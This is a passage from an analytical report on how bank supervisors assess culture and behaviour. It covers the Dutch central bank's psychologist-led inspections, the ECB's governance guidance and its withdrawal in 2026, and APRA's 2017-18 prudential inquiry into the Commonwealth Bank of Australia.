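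That is 12.5 assessments a year, or about 0.96 for each of the 13 experts. The team was smaller in its early years, so the true average was probably a little higher; with ten people throughout, it would be 1.25. Each assessment therefore took at most about one year of one specialist's time, since the experts also followed up old cases and helped with DNB's annual review of risks across the sector. Each expert saw more than one institution a year. If four people worked on every assessment, each expert would take part in about four a year.

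DNB's inspections were fairly intensive. A typical one included 20 to 25 interviews, and the inspectors spent around two months gathering evidence before they observed a board meeting. Raaijmakers later said, in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, that DNB's biggest challenge had always been doing such deep reviews on a larger scale. The annual risk review covered more institutions, but in less depth.

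DNB used a metric in an early pilot but abandoned it. Its staff had concluded that assessing a culture requires judgement about the particular institution, and that a set of measurable variables would probably become a box-ticking exercise. A scoring system could have made the work easier to hand over to ordinary supervisors. Without one, DNB continued to depend on a small number of trained people.

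### What psychologists add, and what they lack

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), a review of examinations of 19 banks since 2015, gives a good example of what a psychologist can contribute. At two banks, senior managers worked together badly. Decisions were slow, and the banks had not properly dealt with integrity failings that DNB had identified or involved their risk and compliance functions enough in important decisions. Both boards had also split into opposing groups. A supervisor who had only the minutes might have asked both boards for the same changes.

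The inspectors found that the two conflicts had different causes. At one bank, the directors disagreed about what the bank was for, and so about how much the commercial side should matter compared with the control functions. At the other, they disagreed about whether to rely on loyal managers with long records or on newcomers. DNB considered this difference essential to resolving the conflicts, because it affected who felt threatened and who needed to talk to whom. DNB does not report whether either bank resolved its conflict, so the example shows how the diagnosis could be useful but not that it was correct.

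Hiring psychologists also influenced what DNB looked for. Smeehuijzen wrote the article with, among others, Deborah Rupp, an organisational psychologist, and John Conley, who teaches law and anthropology. They admire DNB's method from a psychological perspective and consider it suitable for judging how a board works, but anthropology leads them to doubt that a better board will change the culture of a company with tens of thousands of employees, most of whom never see the directors make a decision.

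An anthropologist would usually spend longer in an organisation and talk to more people below the top. One banker similarly recommended giving DNB's inspectors "three months of open space with no instructions". With about ten people, DNB could have done this at only a few institutions.

Most of the bankers' complaints about the inspectors concerned age and experience. A member of the banking community said that older board members found it awkward to have a 32-year-old checking whether they did their job well. Another interviewee worried that the work was becoming a hobby for psychologists. People usually attributed the complaints about seniority to unnamed colleagues, and the industry interviewees generally agreed that the supervisors were professional and respectful. But even if the complaints are unfair, the age gap can be a practical problem, because the method depends on directors taking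 uncomfortable feedback seriously.

Psychological training does not teach people to judge whether a loan portfolio is dangerous. A psychologist may notice that a chief executive has silenced the finance chief, but needs a banking specialist to say whether the objection was sound. Financial supervisors who pick up behavioural methods without the training have the reverse problem. One banker warned that giving this "toolbox" to unskilled people would "create a monster", because they could misjudge a whole institution. DNB sensibly addressed both problems by mixing professions, though the team still relied on colleagues for most of the financial analysis.

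### Working with the line supervisors

Those colleagues are mainly the institution's regular supervisors, known as line supervisors, who brief the behavioural team before an inspection and receive its assessment afterwards. The briefing gives the psychologists financial knowledge and a history of the institution, and the assessment gives the line supervisors an explanation for behaviour that has puzzled them. Smeehuijzen and colleagues saw an internal DNB survey suggesting that line supervisors felt better informed, but did not interview any themselves.

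Some of the interviewed bankers complained that senior managers would open up in confidential conversations, then hear nothing more after the team left. Some in the industry wanted more experienced observers and more follow-up, and suggested that DNB also employ psychologists among the line supervisors. Smeehuijzen and colleagues also wanted DNB to make behaviour part of daily supervision, because the effect of an occasional visit could fade.

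But combining the roles more closely could make candour harder. DNB acknowledged in 2023 that an open dialogue can conflict with the need to give an institution a clear supervisory message. It also admitted that its detailed questions and demands might reinforce the habit of rushing to quick fixes, which its behavioural experts were trying to break. If one supervisor asks a board to reflect and another asks it for an action plan within days, the board will probably prioritise the plan.

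The psychologists' influence depends partly on their colleagues' powers. The psychologists can question a board and keep coming back, and they say that this is usually enough. In one case that several interviewees hinted at, DNB persuaded a chief executive to leave, and he later thanked DNB because he had known he was wrong for the job. But many bankers believed that the team's findings reached the officials who run fit and proper tests, and so could end a career. One said that "every meeting with the DNB" was part of that test.

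DNB's staff told Conley and colleagues that their inspections had no direct connection to the testing of directors. They accepted that a line supervisor might pass a concern to the testing officials. One said an inspection might lead to a new test of a director, but that this had never happened. A lawyer who advised many boards thought that far less would have changed if directors had not feared the test. If the lawyer is right, the psychologists succeeded partly because of a sanction they said they did not use, and a regulator that copied the team without a comparable power might get weaker results.

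### Raaijmakers's four types of supervision

Raaijmakers's later article, *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*, sorts the ways regulators deal with culture by whether supervisors visit the institution or work off-site from documents and data, and by whether they study formal or informal drivers of behaviour. Formal drivers are those an institution has set out on paper, such as reporting lines, job descriptions and bonus schemes. Informal drivers include relationships, beliefs and unwritten rules.

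Raaijmakers writes that formal drivers require less specialist expertise, but she does not estimate staff costs for any type. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from the work involved, except for the DNB figure, which comes from the calculation above.

| Type | Where supervisors work, and what they study | Examples | Likely demand on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | On-site, formal drivers | Inspections of governance, responsibilities or pay | Inspectors' time, but little psychological expertise |
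| Detecting | Off-site, formal drivers | Adding risky behaviours to the regular risk review | Lowest per institution, because supervisors already do the review |
| Mixed | Off-site, with informal drivers included | Industry-wide surveys and self-assessments | Moderate, because others collect the evidence but experts must interpret it |
| Intensive | On-site, informal drivers | DNB's behaviour and culture inspections | Up to about one specialist-year per assessment |

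Some practices do not fit neatly into one type. Raaijmakers places accountability regimes, which make named executives responsible for set areas, between selective and detecting. A regulator's conference for bankers could count as detecting or mixed, depending on whether the speakers discuss bonuses or trust.

She found that supervisors worked mostly on formal drivers and did much of their work off-site. The Covid pandemic may explain part of this, but she thought supervisors also preferred to study the tangible side of banks from a distance. She thinks informal drivers are almost impossible to assess from documents alone, and wants supervisors to do more intensive work. She helped to create this approach, so her preference is unsurprising, but the case of the two divided boards supports her point about documents.

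She also proposes spreading the work among more people. A regulator would keep a core of experts in behavioural science, data science, organisational development and risk management, and teach its other supervisors to recognise behavioural risks. Machine-learning tools would search audit systems, internal policies and other records for warning signs, which could let a small team compare many institutions. These tools might help the regulator choose where to inspect, but by her own argument they could not replace the interviews.

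### Other regulators

Raaijmakers told Starling Insights that Australia, a couple of European countries and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had adopted some of DNB's work. She said that all of them had first been through some kind of painful experience, and that Canada had been slower because its financial industry was "very easygoing". Regulators could adopt some of the work without sending psychologists into boardrooms.

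In her scheme, the self-assessments that APRA required of Australian institutions count as mixed supervision, which relies on the institutions to examine themselves. Conley and colleagues report that the New York Fed collected policy papers and held conferences on bank culture. Her British example, a series of surveys by the Financial Services Culture Board, is also off-site. Such work needs far fewer specialists than the Dutch method, and regulators could start it without first deciding that boardroom psychology was part of their job.

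Many supervisors and central bankers needed convincing that culture and behaviour were relevant to their work. In *Bank Culture and the Official Sector*, Held and Noone felt they had to explain why two central-bank lawyers were interested in culture, usually a subject for anthropologists, philosophers and psychologists. In a 2018 IMF working paper, Khan still thought that supervisors and central banks had not realised the full potential of behavioural methods.

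The Dutch markets authority, the AFM, helped to challenge DNB's findings and worked with DNB on the 2014 review of major reforms. DNB also took its method abroad through the ECB's supervision of euro-area banks, and nine of the 19 banks in its 2023 review were foreign.

### Staff who moved to the banks

By April 2018, Raaijmakers had left DNB to become global head of behavioural risk at ING, one of the largest Dutch banks. Wieke Scholten, a psychologist who spent five years as a senior supervisor of behaviour and culture at DNB, has also been head of behavioural risk at the British bank NatWest. Raaijmakers writes that many banks have added behavioural science to their own risk management, so people with this experience can work for banks as well as the regulator.

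Such moves can serve DNB's purpose, because it wants banks to examine their own behaviour, but they can also make its inspections less reliable. A former inspector knows what the inspectors look for, which could help a bank to correct its faults or to hide them. One chief executive told Conley and colleagues that his board settled its disagreements before the meeting DNB came to observe, in case the inspectors misunderstood them. A board that knew the method well would deliberately leave a few disagreements for the inspectors to see.

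Each departure also takes away a large share of the experience in a team of about ten, and some bankers already considered the inspectors too junior. The 2015 handbook explained the theory and procedure to newcomers, but they still needed experience to tell a polite board from a frightened one, and DNB had rejected the kind of metric that would have made this experience less important. Nuijts provided some continuity by leading the work from the beginning until at least his visit to Australia.

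### The unit in 2026

DNB no longer lists an expert centre with "culture" in its name. Its organisation chart for 1 July 2026 has two units called Business Models, Governance and Behaviour, one among the banking units and one labelled an expert centre (DNB, 2026). These units apparently succeeded Nuijts's team, and their names already appeared in the May 2025 chart (DNB, 2025).

Neither chart includes staff numbers, so they don't show whether DNB has more or fewer psychologists than before the change of name. Combining business models and behaviour in one unit could give the psychologists some of the financial knowledge they lacked, since the unit would examine both how a bank makes its money and how its directors make decisions. It could equally leave them with less time for work in boardrooms.

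## Culture supervision across the euro area, 2014 to 2026

In November 2014 the ECB replaced national authorities such as DNB as the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks. This European supervision grew out of the 2008 crisis, and the ECB reviewed 108 banks in 2026, according to *EZB sieht Banken robust trotz Krisen und spricht Warnung aus* (2026), a report by the Swiss news agency AWP. National authorities still supervise the smaller banks and supply staff to the ECB's joint supervisory teams, each of which oversees one large bank.

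### How the Dutch method reached the ECB

DNB's inspectors examined foreign banks under the new arrangement. Frank Elderson is another link between DNB and the ECB. He joined DNB's executive board in 2011, soon after the culture programme began, and left at the end of 2020 for the ECB, where he is now vice-chair of the board that oversees bank supervision.

The clearest sign of Dutch influence is the vocabulary of the ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). The ECB writes that cultural patterns appear in decision-making, leadership and communication, and that group dynamics and collective mindsets drive them. DNB's iceberg model has the same three kinds of behaviour and the same two deeper layers. Any psychologist might use one or two of these terms, but using all five in the same arrangement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

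The ECB could adopt DNB's terms more easily than its inspections. DNB needed up to about one specialist-year for each assessment, so at that rate the ECB would need about 36 specialists to inspect 108 banks once every three years. The law firm Covington (2024) reports that the ECB carried out "risk culture deep dives" at selected banks before it published the draft. Otherwise, the ECB judges culture mostly through the channels it uses for every other risk.

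### The channels

European law gives the ECB an explicit reason to look at culture, whereas DNB had to derive one from banks' duty to run a sound business. The Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law on bank supervision, requires supervisors to include a bank's "corporate culture and values" in their regular review, along with its governance and its board members' ability to do their jobs.

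The ECB assesses banks every year in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). Each joint supervisory team grades its bank from 1, the best score, to 4 on business model, governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity, then gives it an overall score.

In its suitability checks, the ECB considers whether each director has the reputation, experience, time and independence of mind for the post, and whether the directors together understand the bank's business and main risks. It distinguishes independence of mind from formal independence, which means having no ties to the bank or its managers that could influence a director's judgement. A supervisor can largely establish formal independence from a director's career and family connections. Independence of mind is a pattern of behaviour, and a director with no ties to the bank may still never contradict its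 chief executive.

The ECB also sends inspectors into banks to examine governance and controls in more depth, and runs reviews that compare many banks on one subject. In 2015 it reviewed governance and risk appetite (the amount and kinds of risk a bank is willing to take) at all the large banks, then set out its expectations of them in a supervisory statement in June 2016. It reviewed governance at smaller banks in 2021, and the effectiveness and diversity of large banks' boards from 2022 to 2024.

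### From a weak score to more capital or an order

The ECB uses the annual review to set each bank's Pillar 2 requirement, a capital add-on. The average requirement was about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets in the 2025 round, according to the ECB's *Risultati aggregati SREP 2025* (2025). The review covers governance, so a weak governance score can contribute to a higher requirement. For a bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, an extra quarter of a percentage point would mean €500 million more capital.

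The published total doesn't show how much of the average comes from governance. The ECB did report one other component separately, an add-on for leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have heavy debts), which averaged 0.16 percentage points at six banks. In 2026 the ECB first used a revised method. *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM* (2026), a Greek news report from Newmoney, says the method is meant to tie each bank's requirement more closely to its specific risks.

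More often, the ECB tells a bank what to fix through what it calls qualitative measures, which might require the bank to change the composition of its board or strengthen its internal controls. In the 2025 round, 17% of new measures concerned internal governance, second only to credit risk at 40%, according to the ECB press release published by the Banque de France (2025). The ECB (2025) also used legally binding measures for severe weaknesses that inspections or comparisons between banks had uncovered. Its founding regulation lets it order a bank to strengthen its arrangements, processes and strategies.

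The published scores are a rough guide to how well banks are governed. GlobalCapital's *Weaker governance is 'greatest concern' for banking sector, warns ECB* reported that, in an earlier round, the ECB judged internal governance to be poor at more than three quarters of banks. The average overall score has since improved, from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025, which the consultancy iason (2026) calls the best since 2016. Banks with the weak score of 3- improved, and scores clustered more around the middle. But an overall score also reflects profits and capital, which can improve without any change in the board. Despite some improvement in governance, iason lists board effectiveness and risk culture among the weaknesses that persisted.

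### The draft guide of July 2024

By 2024 the ECB had concluded that banks' progress on governance and culture had "not generally been sufficient". On 24 July that year it published the draft guide, which was to replace the 2016 statement, and invited comments until 16 October. The draft defined risk culture as the "collective mindset and the shared set of norms, attitudes and behaviours" that relate to the awareness, management and control of risks throughout a bank. The ECB had added "collective mindset" to the EBA's existing definition, which already included norms, attitudes and behaviours.

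The ECB divided risk culture into four dimensions that closely match the FSB's four indicators of 2014. Under each it listed warning signs, or red flags, in a bank's formal arrangements and in its behaviour. Some of them are:

| Dimension | In formal arrangements | In behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top and leadership | Few formally independent directors; a weak policy on conflicts of interest | Staff are dismissive of compliance and supervision; a few managers hold most of the power |
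| Communication, challenge and diversity | A faulty whistleblowing process; committees and reporting routes that hinder debate | A few directors dominate discussion; staff are too afraid to report mistakes |
| Incentives | Missing or ambiguous bonus criteria; no link between bonuses and risk appetite | Promotions ignore misconduct; the chief risk officer's pay depends mainly on commercial targets |
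| Accountability | Control functions with too few staff and too little standing; no thorough way of learning from mistakes | Business units leave risk to the second and third lines; people see risk management as an obstacle |

A joint team could find most of the formal signs by reading a bank's documents. The behavioural signs are harder to see from outside, because employees who are afraid are unlikely to say so in writing. The ECB told its supervisors to consider the signs together and case by case, since any of them might have a cause other than culture.

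Much of the draft concerned boards. The ECB wanted directors to prepare thoroughly, get information from sources other than the executives, and help to set the agenda. It described constructive challenge as asking "the right question at the right time with the right intent". Directors could also challenge executives in private, but the ECB expected substantial debate in meetings, recorded in the minutes. Supervisors can check minutes more easily than behaviour in a live meeting, but a board can also improve its minutes more easily than its behaviour.

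The ECB also wanted the chair to be a non-executive, preferably an independent one. It thought a chief executive who sat through entire committee meetings might inhibit the other directors. At the end of 2023, about 60% of the non-executive directors at large banks were formally independent. The ECB wrote that it had often had more concerns about weak oversight at banks with very few such directors, but it gave no figures. Supervisors who regard a lack of independent directors as a warning sign may also look harder for problems at those banks.

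The ECB's main concern about the control functions (risk management, compliance and internal audit) was their independence from the executives they check. One of its warning signs was executives filtering or reviewing these functions' reports before approval. It recommended that committee chairs meet the heads of the functions one to one. It expected banks to link managers' pay to how well they fixed problems found by auditors and supervisors. According to Covington, the ECB also wanted a bank's risk appetite to shape its strategic goals rather than the other way round.

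The draft also included many good practices that the ECB had seen at banks. Some would probably help a board to think, such as assigning a subject to a particular non-executive before a meeting so that at least one person arrived ready to discuss it. Another was to investigate the causes of a failure without looking for someone to blame. Others were a risk culture dashboard and posters about compliance rules in meeting rooms. A bank can easily show a supervisor its posters, but they aren't evidence that staff feel safe reporting a mistake.

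Like DNB, the ECB left each bank to set its own culture, but its draft went into far more detail about how boards and committees should work. This detail helps supervisors from many countries judge over a hundred banks consistently, but it also makes them more likely to use the text as a checklist.

### What the banks objected to

The ECB wrote that the guide would create no new legal requirements. The law firm Covington warned clients that the ECB might still treat a large, unexplained departure from the guide as a breach of the underlying EU law. It advised them to compare their arrangements with the draft and fix or justify any gaps. The firm did not expect the final version to be very different.

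The ECB received more than 1,000 comments in the consultation. The European Banking Federation, the industry's main association, later objected to a parallel draft, the EBA's revision of its own guidelines on internal governance. Both drafts covered how the same banks should organise their boards. The federation feared that overly detailed guidance would become "de facto binding" (EBF, 2025). It also argued that the EBA's plan to allocate duties to individual non-executives could not work in the several countries where executives and non-executives sit on a single board.

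The EBF's complaint about paperwork is the most relevant to culture, because directors who spend time proving that they debate have less time to debate. The EBF argued that banks might end up producing documents "to satisfy supervisory checklists" instead of arranging their governance to suit their business. As a lobby group, it has an interest in lighter rules, but the FSB had warned of much the same danger in 2013.

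### The replacement of the guide in June 2026

On 26 June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would not finish the guide. It planned instead to publish a report in the first quarter of 2027, once the EBA had completed its revised guidelines. The report would contain only good practices. The decision was part of a review of about 130 ECB publications on supervision, around 40 of which the ECB dropped.

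Elderson cited the comments from the consultation and the EBA's continuing work on the same subject as reasons in a blog post the same day, *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (Elderson, 2026). The wider review was meant to make clear that the ECB's expectations are not law. He wrote that a departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction", and that supervisors should instead explain what risk they see and which legal requirement it relates to. A bank could follow none of the good practices and still comply fully with the law if its own arrangements suited it better.

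Elderson denied that the ECB was lowering its standards. He called bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble, but gave no figures to support this. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) agrees that the standards have not changed. According to the law firm, an ECB guide sets out what supervisors expect from banks in future, whereas a report describes what they have already seen working. The firm expects banks to have more freedom but also more work, because a bank that does things its own way will have to explain why its approach is effective. It recommends that banks document their reasons for not following a good practice, so the change may not reduce paperwork much.

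The contrary view is that the ECB has given up something useful. In 2024 it thought that banks had made too little progress and that clearer expectations would help. A supervisor who tells a reluctant board that its chief executive dominates meetings can now point only to a very general legal duty of sound governance or to a good practice that the board is free to ignore. The board may dispute the finding for longer as a result. This matters most at badly run banks, since well-run ones are more likely to adopt good practices voluntarily.

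The decision brought the ECB closer to DNB in one respect, since DNB had always relied on judgement about the particular institution. But DNB's inspectors based that judgement on interviews, surveys and an observed board meeting. The ECB plans to train most supervisors in the euro area to use its guidance, which is different from training them to study a board. If it removes written expectations without doing more inspections of the Dutch kind, its supervisors will have less to support an unwelcome finding. According to PwC Legal, the ECB will make one temporary exception, keeping its 2016 statement on governance and risk appetite until it has published the replacement.

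### What followed by November 2026

The EBA has since finalised its revised guidelines on internal governance. They are less prescriptive than the draft, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), a law firm's note of 25 November. The EBA relaxed its requirements on how banks record each manager's duties, removed a list of indicators for monitoring diversity, and shortened the waiting period for chief executives who want to become chair of the same bank. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EBA expects banks to make every effort to comply. By completing them, the EBA met the ECB's condition for publishing its own report.

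The EBA also revised its guidelines for the annual review to make supervision simpler and more focused on the main risks. The revised guidelines apply from 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates SREP guidelines* (2026).

The results of the 2026 review, published on 19 November, give some indication of whether supervision has become lighter. *EZB*, a Reuters report (Becker, 2026), states that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks and that the number of new measures fell by about half from the year before. The share concerning internal governance rose from 17% to 24%, and board effectiveness was one of the main subjects. These figures imply that new governance measures fell by about 30%, while those for credit risk fell by almost 60%.

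Better governance probably explains little of that fall. The average overall score stayed at 2.5, and 86% of banks kept their 2025 score, according to a Dow Jones report (Bentzien, 2026). The ECB said it was prioritising the most serious weaknesses, which suggests that it now leaves more of the lesser ones to the banks. It also said it would follow up severe and persistent failings promptly and take enforcement action against banks that did not correct them.

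## The inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2017 and 2018

APRA began examining culture in earnest with an inquiry into a single bank, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), whereas the ECB covers culture in a yearly review of more than a hundred banks. CBA is Australia's largest financial institution. In 2017 it was profitable and well capitalised, but in trouble with several authorities. The inquiry ended in a long public report that quotes the bank's minutes, audit findings and emails.

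### What led to the inquiry

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, sued CBA for allegedly breaching laws against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, began investigating whether CBA's board had met its disclosure and licensing duties, according to the Australian Treasury's *Government backs APRA CBA inquiry* (2017).

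The lawsuit came on top of other scandals. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, list five:

- mis-sold loans for investing in financial products (2008)
- misconduct by financial advisers (2010 to 2011)
- fees for financial advice that customers never received (2012 to 2015)
- an outdated definition of a heart attack in life insurance policies (2016)
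- credit card insurance sold to people it did not suit (2013 to 2018)

On 28 August 2017 APRA (2017) announced an independent inquiry into CBA's governance, culture and accountability. It called the bank financially sound, but said that problems in these areas had damaged its reputation and that the community needed to trust its banks. Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Faces Prudential Inquiry* described the inquiry as an unusual step and noted that opposition politicians wanted a judicial review of the banking industry. The inquiry also served a political purpose, because the government presented it as an example of taking immediate action.

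### How the panel worked

On 8 September 2017, APRA appointed three people to run the inquiry (APRA, 2017). John Laker had been APRA's chairman from 2003 to 2014. Jillian Broadbent was a company director who had worked in banking and sat on the board of Australia's central bank. Graeme Samuel had chaired the competition regulator. CBA paid the costs and promised to cooperate.

Under APRA's terms of reference, the panel had to identify the organisational and cultural causes of the scandals. It also had to judge whether CBA's structure, financial objectives, pay, division of responsibilities or handling of complaints and warnings conflicted with sound risk management, and whether the fixes already under way would be enough. It could not rule on matters before the courts or other regulators, or on individual customers' cases.

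The panel started its investigation in October 2017 and delivered its final report on 30 April 2018. With little more than six months, it focused on the previous five years and did not try to audit the whole bank. It also left out financial advice, because APRA does not supervise that business.

The panel read the minutes and papers of the board, its committees and the top executives' committee, along with risk policies and internal audit reports. It interviewed directors and staff at different levels, held focus groups, surveyed employees and met the regulators and the financial ombudsman. It then used case studies to see how the bank had made particular decisions. A full-time team of APRA staff and consultants from Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork and first drafting, and the consultants supplied comparisons with banks abroad.

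The panel was independent of the bank but less clearly independent of APRA. It relied on APRA's staff, and its members included APRA's former chairman, who had led the regulator for part of the five years under review. Its terms of reference did not cover whether APRA should have acted sooner.

### How success "dulled the senses"

The panel's main conclusion was that CBA's continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", above all to non-financial risk. People at the bank believed that it was well run and cautious, so they saw warnings about compliance or the treatment of customers as minor. The panel called this attitude "chronic ease" and contrasted it with the "chronic unease" that oil, nuclear and aviation companies try to cultivate, in which staff keep looking for what could go wrong next.

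The complacency had understandable causes. CBA ranked first among Australian banks on many financial measures and led the four largest in customer satisfaction. The Australian economy had grown for 27 years without interruption, and the bank's top executives had very little experience of managing in a downturn. Because operational failures had cost little, people assumed the controls were working. One executive told the panel that "we've had it so good for 10 years".

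The satisfaction scores were averages, so they showed little about the customers whom the bank had treated worst. The board received the scores but no figures on complaints. In 2015 a board paper disclosed that the bank had checked only 3.4% of the past year's 885,849 complaints (about 30,000) for signs of wider problems. Those checks had found around 250 possible wider problems. The minutes record that the board noted management's advice to leave the budget unchanged.

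#### Problems that stayed open

CBA's staff reported problems. The former chief executive had run a campaign called SpeakUP, and many employees told the panel they felt safe raising concerns. The number of issues counted by internal audit rose by 24% in 2016. But over the three years to June 2017, the time the bank took to resolve serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days. In the first half of 2016, business units closed 12% of audit issues without fully dealing with the risk.

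Part of the reason was that CBA gave risk projects priority for funding only once they had a high rating, which usually required a bad finding from an auditor or from APRA. One interviewee described APRA's letters as "ammunition" for getting a budget approved.

This differs from the usual account of a poor risk culture, in which people see a danger but are afraid to mention it. Some fear did exist. While 95% of senior managers one level below the top executives were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct, only 68% of middle managers were. Still, a supervisor who asked only whether staff could speak up would have rated the bank too highly.

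#### The board and its committees

The board's audit committee described its own approach as a "light hand on the tiller". Internal audit gave its most serious reports a "Red" rating, but most committee members did not routinely see these reports in full. They relied on a summary that the auditors prepared and the committee's chairman helped to present. The managers responsible for the faults did not normally have to appear before the committee to explain them.

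The risk committee concentrated on financial risks, which its members knew better and could measure more easily. Its chairman and the bank's chief risk officer were respected experts who worked closely together, and other participants came to think that the real discussion had taken place before the meeting. Neither the risk committee nor the audit committee was responsible for making sure that managers fixed serious weaknesses on time. Even so, directors and senior executives told the panel that CBA's governance was very effective, and some called the audit committee "world class".

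#### An over-collegial executive committee

CBA's top executives met every week, but their committee had no power to decide anything, and members called it an "advisory panel" to the chief executive. Before 2011 the executives had competed fiercely, and the former chief executive had encouraged trust and collaboration instead. The inquiry panel thought this had gone too far, because executives now rarely questioned how colleagues ran their parts of the bank.

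The credit card insurance is an example of the result. The policy repaid customers' debt if they fell ill or lost their job. In April 2015 CBA's internal auditors found that the bank had sold it to about 64,000 people who were unemployed when they applied for the card, and so were unlikely to be able to claim for losing a job. One part of the bank issued the policy and another sold it. Their heads disagreed about what to do, and the committee did not settle the matter.

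Branch and telephone staff began asking customers whether they had a job, but online customers got only a warning in the small print. The audit committee heard in February 2016 that the issue was closed. In August 2017 ASIC announced that CBA would refund more than A$10 million to 65,000 customers, and in March 2018 the bank said it would stop selling the product.

The committee's members described the former chief executive's style of questioning as "socratic" and said that the best debater in a meeting sometimes won even when someone else had the better case. An inspector who only counted objections might have thought the discussion healthy.

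#### Unclear accountability and weak penalties

CBA had adopted the three lines, but risk staff in some units did the business's work, which left them less time to check the business. Some important systems had no owner. In 2006, CBA introduced a record of the assets that secure its loans, but an internal audit in December 2014 found that the record had never had an owner in the business. The chief executive eventually had to settle the dispute over ownership by naming two managers.

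The bank also found it hard to blame anyone afterwards. In August 2016 one senior leader objected to pay cuts because no incident had occurred, saying "I find it difficult to 'punish' people for a red audit". Executives told the panel that CBA was reluctant to cut pay without evidence of bad intent.

CBA could reduce bonuses for poor risk management. Managers rated each eligible employee as having fully, partially or not met the bank's requirements, and a rating below "fully met" could lower the bonus. In the 2015/16 financial year, 738 employees were rated "partially met", and 457 of them (62%) lost none of their bonus. Of the other 281 employees, 207 lost 10% or less. No one with this rating at general manager level or above lost anything.

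In 2016 shareholders rejected CBA's pay proposals, partly because bonuses did not reflect risk failures, but also because they thought non-financial measures counted for too much. CBA responded by raising the weight of financial measures in the chief executive's short-term bonus from 40% to 60%. Laker and colleagues warned that this could make financial considerations more influential if the separate check on risk did not work properly.

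### From an audit warning to a lawsuit

The money-laundering case involved nearly all of these weaknesses. Internal audit issued its first Red report on the subject in 2013. In December 2014 the auditors reviewed the fixes and found that the bank had closed four of the five issues without fully addressing the risk.

A second Red report followed in 2015. The auditors wrote that the bank had made no progress on an issue from 2013 because nobody was responsible for its anti-money-laundering processes. The audit committee discussed the report in August 2015 but did not formally refer it to the risk committee. The board learned of the matter from a routine regulatory report and asked for the risk committee to receive an update later that year. Risk committee members who did not also sit on the audit committee told the panel they could not remember receiving the audit reports.

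Between 2014 and 2016, several executives were worried about weaknesses in their own businesses, and some told the risk department. Their committee first responded as a group in March 2016. Before then, it had mostly endorsed funding for projects.

In September 2016 the auditors issued a third Red report and repeated that significant problems from 2013 and 2015 remained. Two months later the risk department ranked compliance with the money-laundering laws as the bank's greatest operational risk. That month a management committee tried to work out who was responsible for a failure to tell AUSTRAC about transactions above a set threshold. It found little documentation, and the executives in charge of the deposit machines involved had left.

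In early August 2017 the board's remuneration committee proposed cutting the short-term bonuses of the chief executive and the other top executives by 10%, with further cuts of 10% to 25% for particular failings. Then AUSTRAC announced its lawsuit, and the board cut those bonuses to zero. The panel concluded that the remuneration committee had known enough before the lawsuit to impose a heavier penalty.

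This history is stronger evidence than the interviews, because much of it comes from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. It clearly shows that the bank was repeatedly warned and failed to act. It is weaker evidence that financial success was the cause, since the same delay could occur at a struggling bank if no one was responsible for the process and two committees did not pass on information.

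Testing the panel's explanation would require comparing CBA with other banks, and the available comparisons are mixed. The panel found that some peers handled serious audit findings much more strictly than CBA did. But it also thought that many of CBA's core problems existed across the industry, and a separate APRA review found that other large institutions rarely cut individual executives' pay either.

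### What the panel told CBA to change

The panel attached 30 recommendations to its findings on governance, accountability and culture:

| What they change | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The board and its committees | 5 | Better information on non-financial risk; managers answer directly to the audit committee for serious faults |
| The executive committee | 3 | Collective responsibility for the whole bank; a new committee for non-financial risk |
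| Risk management and compliance | 7 | Businesses take responsibility for their risks; the head of compliance gets more authority and access to the board |
| Handling of problems and complaints | 4 | No tolerance for late repairs; reports on complaints go to the board |
| Spending and customer decisions | 2 | Money for risk projects before they become urgent; leaders ask "should we?" as well as "can we?" |
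| Accountability and pay | 5 | Executives answer for results even when other departments do the work; clearer rules for cutting bonuses |
| Leaders' behaviour and values | 4 | More self-reflection and constructive challenge; better relations between businesses and risk staff |

The panel wrote that cultural factors lay "at the heart" of CBA's shortcomings, but most of its recommendations are for changes to committees, reports, duties and pay, which are formal drivers in Raaijmakers's terms. The panel may have expected these changes to alter people's habits. It is also easier to check whether the board receives complaint figures than whether executives have become more reflective.

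The panel was cautious about the bank's repair programme, which was ambitious but still undefined in many areas. CBA had a record of late projects and of problems that came back after managers had declared them solved. The panel also warned the bank not to respond with more bureaucracy, which was a danger with so many recommendations to carry out.

APRA (2018) published the report on 1 May 2018. On the same day, it added A$1 billion to CBA's capital requirement, accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank and asked the largest institutions for written self-assessments.

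### How it differed from a Dutch inspection

APRA set up this inquiry after a lawsuit and years of scandal, when customers had already been harmed. DNB can inspect a board before anything has gone badly wrong. But the scandals made it hard for CBA to deny that it had a problem, an advantage DNB often lacks when it warns a board whose results are still good.

APRA promised a public report before it had named the panel, whereas DNB keeps its findings about an institution confidential. Publication lets outsiders judge the evidence and other banks learn from it. It could also frighten depositors, which may be why APRA repeatedly said that CBA was financially sound. A public inquiry into a weak bank would be much riskier.

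DNB sends its own staff, who also observe a board meeting. APRA instead appointed three senior outsiders with careers in regulation and business, who relied mainly on documents, interviews and the survey. They would have learned little about the period that mattered from watching CBA's board, because a new chair had taken over in 2017 and was already changing how the board worked.

DNB examines past decisions to find habits that could cause trouble later. The panel examined them to explain failures that were already widely known, and looked ahead mainly when it assessed the fixes. Warnings look clearer in hindsight, but three Red reports on the same subject would have been hard to misread at the time.

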